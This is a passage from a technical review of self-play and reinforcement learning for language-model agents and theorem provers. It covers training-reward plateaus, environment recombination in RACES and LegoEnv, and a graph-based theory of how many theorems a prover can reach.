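Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.3 to 0.8 on half of the problems and lowers it from 0.02 to 0.002 on the other half. The average score with one attempt rises from 16% to 40%. But the expected share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 70%, because the trained model has almost stopped producing the rarer solutions.

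The Absolute Zero models showed a mild version of this pattern. They beat their starting models with few attempts, but the starting models did better with many. The starting models' advantage was not statistically significant, so the results don't show that self-play removed abilities, but they give no sign that it added any either. Cai and colleagues likewise found a slight drop at 256 attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning.

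The paper also gives a theoretical reason for this limit. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model samples, so it can't give probability to solutions that the starting model would never produce. Strictly, this rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability. In practice, the limit depends on how many attempts the system can make and on whether easier tasks can make a rare solution more common. Bailey and colleagues' Lean solver eventually proved theorems that reinforcement learning alone had missed, but its proposer had access to the unsolved theorems and the run included millions of attempts.

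### Rising training reward, flat test scores

The training reward can hide a plateau. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write environments in which an agent handles office work across several applications, such as paying only the invoices that a manager has approved. They then trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 1,516 of these environments. Before training, the model had solved 1,296 of them in one to six of eight attempts and had failed all eight attempts on the other 220.

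Jiang and colleagues tested the model on AutomationBench, a set of 600 business workflows that shares no applications with the training environments. The untrained model passed 37.6%. From step 40 to the end of the run, the pass rate stayed between 38.3% and 41.3% while the training reward kept rising. They conclude that the model had learned what would transfer and was now fitting the training environments.

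The gain is uncertain. Every checkpoint tested scored above the starting model, but only one of 18 comparisons was significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. The experiment was also a single run. Its set of environments was fixed, so a repetitive proposer can't explain the plateau. A self-play system could plateau in the same way if its new tasks were too similar to the old ones.

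Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, found a similar mismatch. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 200 steps on single environments or combinations of them. The model earned more training reward on the single environments throughout, but its average on six outside benchmarks soon leveled off and ended at 50.4%. With the combined environments, the average kept rising and reached 51.9%. Developers therefore need a test outside the training tasks to see when useful learning has stopped.

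### Tasks that never get written

A correct verifier doesn't help an agent learn a skill that none of the tasks require. Every request in LegoEnv requires at least one change, so the agent is never rewarded for declining to act. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two weaker models on successful attempts from these environments. The models' scores on a test of recognizing when not to call a tool then fell from 83.2% to 75.0% and from 84.6% to 79.4%.

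Models can also write too narrow a range of tasks. LegoEnv normally takes its goals from descriptions of real workflows. When Jiang and colleagues had a model write 3,471 replacement goals from lists of what each application could do, the number that involved creating a record or deleting or archiving a row rose from 62 to 703. The number that involved replying to or updating a helpdesk ticket fell from 302 to 34. Qwen3.6-27B scored 27.3% on AutomationBench after training on the model-written goals and 30.3% after training on the same amount of data with the original goals. Each figure comes from one training run, but the gap is much larger than the variation between repeated tests.

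Measuring the solver's pass rate doesn't fill such gaps, because the system can only measure it on tasks that already exist. Even if the proposer writes a task in an area where the solver is weak, the difficulty reward may discourage similar tasks. Tool-R0 gives its full difficulty reward for a task that the solver passes in two to six of eight attempts and nothing for one it never passes. On average, a task with a true pass rate of 50% earns about 0.97, while one with a true pass rate of 2% earns about 0.09.

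Tool-R0 also samples the solver's answers to each candidate task and keeps the task only if those answers consistently agree with the proposer's reference answer. This removes many wrong reference answers. But if the solver always makes the same mistake on some kind of task, the filter discards the correctly labeled tasks that could have exposed the mistake.

Tasks that a model never solves are often broken, but some are just too hard. In one round of building LegoEnv, the stronger Qwen3.8-27B failed all eight attempts in 1,324 environments. A diagnosis agent blamed the verifier in 52% of these cases, usually because it checked for something the task had not specified, and faulty data or tools in 23%. The other 25%, about 330 environments, were sound but too hard. A system that discards every unsolved task would lose these environments, which show most directly what the model can't yet do.

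### Raising difficulty without using the solver's failures

Many systems use the current solver's attempts to find its weaknesses, then write tasks that target them. Environment evolution, a method introduced in September 2026 for command-line agents, does not base new tasks on these attempts. Its developers argue that relying on them limits generalization and leaves too little learning signal as the solver gets stronger. Attempts can reveal weaknesses only in situations that existing tasks create, so new tasks based on them may leave the same areas uncovered.

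The method starts with existing environments and makes them harder in small steps. Several agents work together to change the environments along three directions, which the developers derived from the learning objective for multi-turn tasks. The model then trains on successive generations of these environments. The changes are off-policy, meaning they don't depend on attempts by the model being trained.

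The evolved environments were consistently harder for Hy4 preview, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so their difficulty was not specific to one model. Reinforcement learning on them raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 14.4 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B and 18.0 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. These gains show that the method can train capable agents, but showing that it covers more blind spots than a method based on the solver's attempts would require a direct comparison with the same starting environments and the same amount of training.

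A schedule that doesn't adapt to the solver may move too fast or too slowly. Tool-R0's experiments support adapting. After training, the 1.5B model scored 41.7% when the proposer stayed untrained and 43.5% when the proposer's reward left out difficulty, compared with 47.8% for the full method.

RLVE combines the two approaches. The solver's accuracy sets the pace of training but not its subject matter, which comes from human-written programs.

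### Novelty scores and recombination

A novelty score like EvoEnv's rewards the proposer for tasks that look different from earlier ones, but most of EvoEnv's environments still involved number theory. Two tasks can have very different embeddings and still require the same reasoning.

Recombination changes the structure of the task instead. Xiang and colleagues' system, RACES, starts with 300 environments and connects two of them when the output of one has the same type as the input of the other. For example, the task in one environment might be to find the differences between neighboring numbers, in a second to find running totals, and in a third to find the largest number. If the input is 3, 4, 8, 10 and 13, the first gives 1, 4, 2 and 3, the second turns these into 1, 5, 7 and 10, and the third gives 10. The program can compute each step, so it can compute the answer to the whole chain.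 RACES runs every chain and discards those that crash, take too long or produce invalid values.

RACES turns these environments into four kinds of question:

- In a sequential question, the solver carries out the steps in order and earns the share it gets right before its first mistake.
- In a parallel question, it solves several unrelated problems in one answer.
- In a sorting question, it sees the starting value, the result and the shuffled steps, and has to find an order that works. In the example, taking running totals before differences would give 13 instead of 10.
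- In a selection question, it also has to leave out steps that don't belong.

Parallel questions resemble the bundles of easy tasks that a proposer could use to inflate difficulty. RACES has no proposer to reward for doing this, because a program samples each question's kind and length.

The table gives average scores in percent on the six benchmarks. For each model, both kinds of training used the same number of questions and steps.

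| Model | Before training | Single environments | Combined environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |

Combining 50 environments gave the 4B model a score of 50.8%, slightly above its score with all 300 used individually. For the DeepSeek model, the corresponding scores were 50.2% and 48.8%. The tables don't report variation across training runs, so small differences may not replicate, but combining 50 environments scored higher for all three models.

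As sequential chains grew from two steps to six, the 4B model earned less reward and its attempts at the same question tended to differ less, which weakens the GRPO signal. Xiang and colleagues report the best benchmark average with five steps, but the averages for all the lengths tested lie between 50.7% and 51.2%, too close to establish an ideal length.

LegoEnv recombines larger parts: a goal, a business rule, a dataset and one or more applications. Its builders took 1,394 starting designs from real workflows and made 3,400 more by replacing a goal or rule or adding a part. The parts have to fit together, so a rule about deadlines, for instance, needs a dataset with dates. Only 13% to 14% of randomly assembled designs met all the requirements, so the builders edited designs that already worked.

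Adding a new type of part to the environments, explicit business rules, also seems to help. Qwen3.6-27B scored 29.5% on AutomationBench after training on a sample that included environments with these rules, and 25.5% after training on an equally large sample from before the builders introduced them. The difference was right at the 5% significance level in a task-by-task comparison.

Recombination can arrange known steps in new ways, but it can't add a fact or method that none of the parts contain. When a failure exposes a missing capability, LegoEnv can add an application, a type of operation or a dataset. SPICE similarly draws new material from outside documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the candidate environments for RACES, so neither experiment shows how well a model could recombine environments it wrote itself.

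### Theorems as a graph

In theorem proving, one can describe variety by how theorems are connected. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats each theorem as a point in a graph and links pairs that are about equally hard for every prover under consideration. The solver is the prover, and the proposer is a random walk that moves from a known theorem to one of its neighbors.

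The analysis rests on five assumptions:

1. Training starts with a supply of theorems that have known proofs.
2. If every theorem in a training distribution has a known proof, enough samples from it will produce a prover that succeeds with probability at least p on all but a small share ε of that distribution.
3. A prover's success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. The system can list the neighbors of any theorem.
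5. The graph is infinite, each theorem has finitely many neighbors, and every finite group of theorems has enough links to theorems outside it.

In each round, the system trains the prover, moves at random from known theorems to neighbors, and keeps the neighbors that the prover can prove with probability at least p/2. By the third assumption, these include every neighbor of a theorem that the prover has mastered. The system samples and checks proofs of the new theorems, then trains the prover on them in the next round.

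### Why good connections allow exponential growth

For a walk that chooses each neighbor with equal probability, the fifth assumption says that there is a constant κ such that, for every finite group A of theorems,

$$\frac{\text{links from } A \text{ to the outside}}{\text{sum of the numbers of links at each theorem in } A} \ge \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

However large the group becomes, at least this share of the walk's possible moves leads out of it. Chen and Li track how concentrated the training distribution is. If it is spread evenly over N theorems and every theorem has the same number of links, the concentration is proportional to 1/N. Each step of the walk multiplies the concentration by at most (1 − 1/(2κ²))². Discarding theorems that the prover can't yet handle can undo some of this, by a factor of up to 1/(1 − ε)². The number of theorems that the prover can prove after t rounds is therefore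 at least

$$c\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^{2t}$$

where c is a positive constant that depends on ε and the starting distribution. This grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). The guarantee holds with high probability as long as training rarely fails in any one round.

In an infinite tree where every theorem has three neighbors, a group of n theorems has at most n − 1 links inside it. Each of these uses two of the group's 3n link ends, so at least n + 2 ends, more than a third, lead out of the group. Here κ = 3, and the training error must stay below 1/18, or about 5.6%. If training starts from one theorem and the error is 1%, the formula guarantees about 12,000 theorems after 100 rounds. At an error of 5%, it guarantees only about three.

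If theorems form an endless line, only two links lead out of any group of consecutive theorems, however long the group is, so no value of κ works. After 100 rounds, the walk can have reached at most 201 theorems. Chen and Li illustrate a theorem graph with a family of problems about finding exponents, which forms a finite ring. The example shows how theorems might be linked but doesn't satisfy the fifth assumption.

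The theorem therefore shows what would make exponential growth possible, but not that real mathematics has this structure. The second assumption also ignores a practical limit, because it lets the prover learn each new distribution equally well, however many theorems it covers. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a model of fixed size can absorb only a limited amount of structure. The random walk has no reward to exploit, so the result doesn't cover a trained proposer that narrows its output to increase its reward. In the worst case, the number of starting samples needed for round t grows in proportion to (1/(1 − ε))^t.

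### Many theorems or different ones

Exponential growth in the number of proved theorems doesn't guarantee variety, since a prover could learn endless arithmetic problems with ever larger numbers. Chen and Li point to this problem in two earlier systems. STP needed a filter to remove artificially complicated theorems, and Minimo's proposer wrote longer statements rather than deeper ones.

Their measure of variety counts the theorems within τ links of anything the prover can prove. A prover that can prove three theorems in each of two clusters has more theorems it can't yet prove within that distance than one that can prove six in a single cluster.

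To increase this number, Chen and Li's improved proposer estimates where a random walk of τ steps from each neighbor would end. It gives less weight to neighbors in the same cluster, because their walks end in much the same places, and more weight to neighbors whose walks end elsewhere. In a large graph, a trained embedding model could estimate how much these destinations overlap.

Chen and Li prove a benefit for graphs made of equal clusters. Suppose each cluster has 1,000 theorems, all linked to one another, and each theorem also has one link to each of four other clusters. An ordinary random walk leaves its cluster on only 4 of 1,003 moves, or 0.4%. The improved proposer chooses roughly equally among its own cluster and the four others, so it leaves about 80% of the time.

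The look-ahead needs a suitable length. With τ = 0, every neighbor looks different, and with a very long walk, all neighbors lead to the same overall distribution. The proof does not cover graphs with irregular clusters, although Chen and Li expect a similar benefit there. The method also needs links that reflect how theorems are proved. If links reflected only similar wording, the proposer could move between many clusters and still practice one kind of proof.
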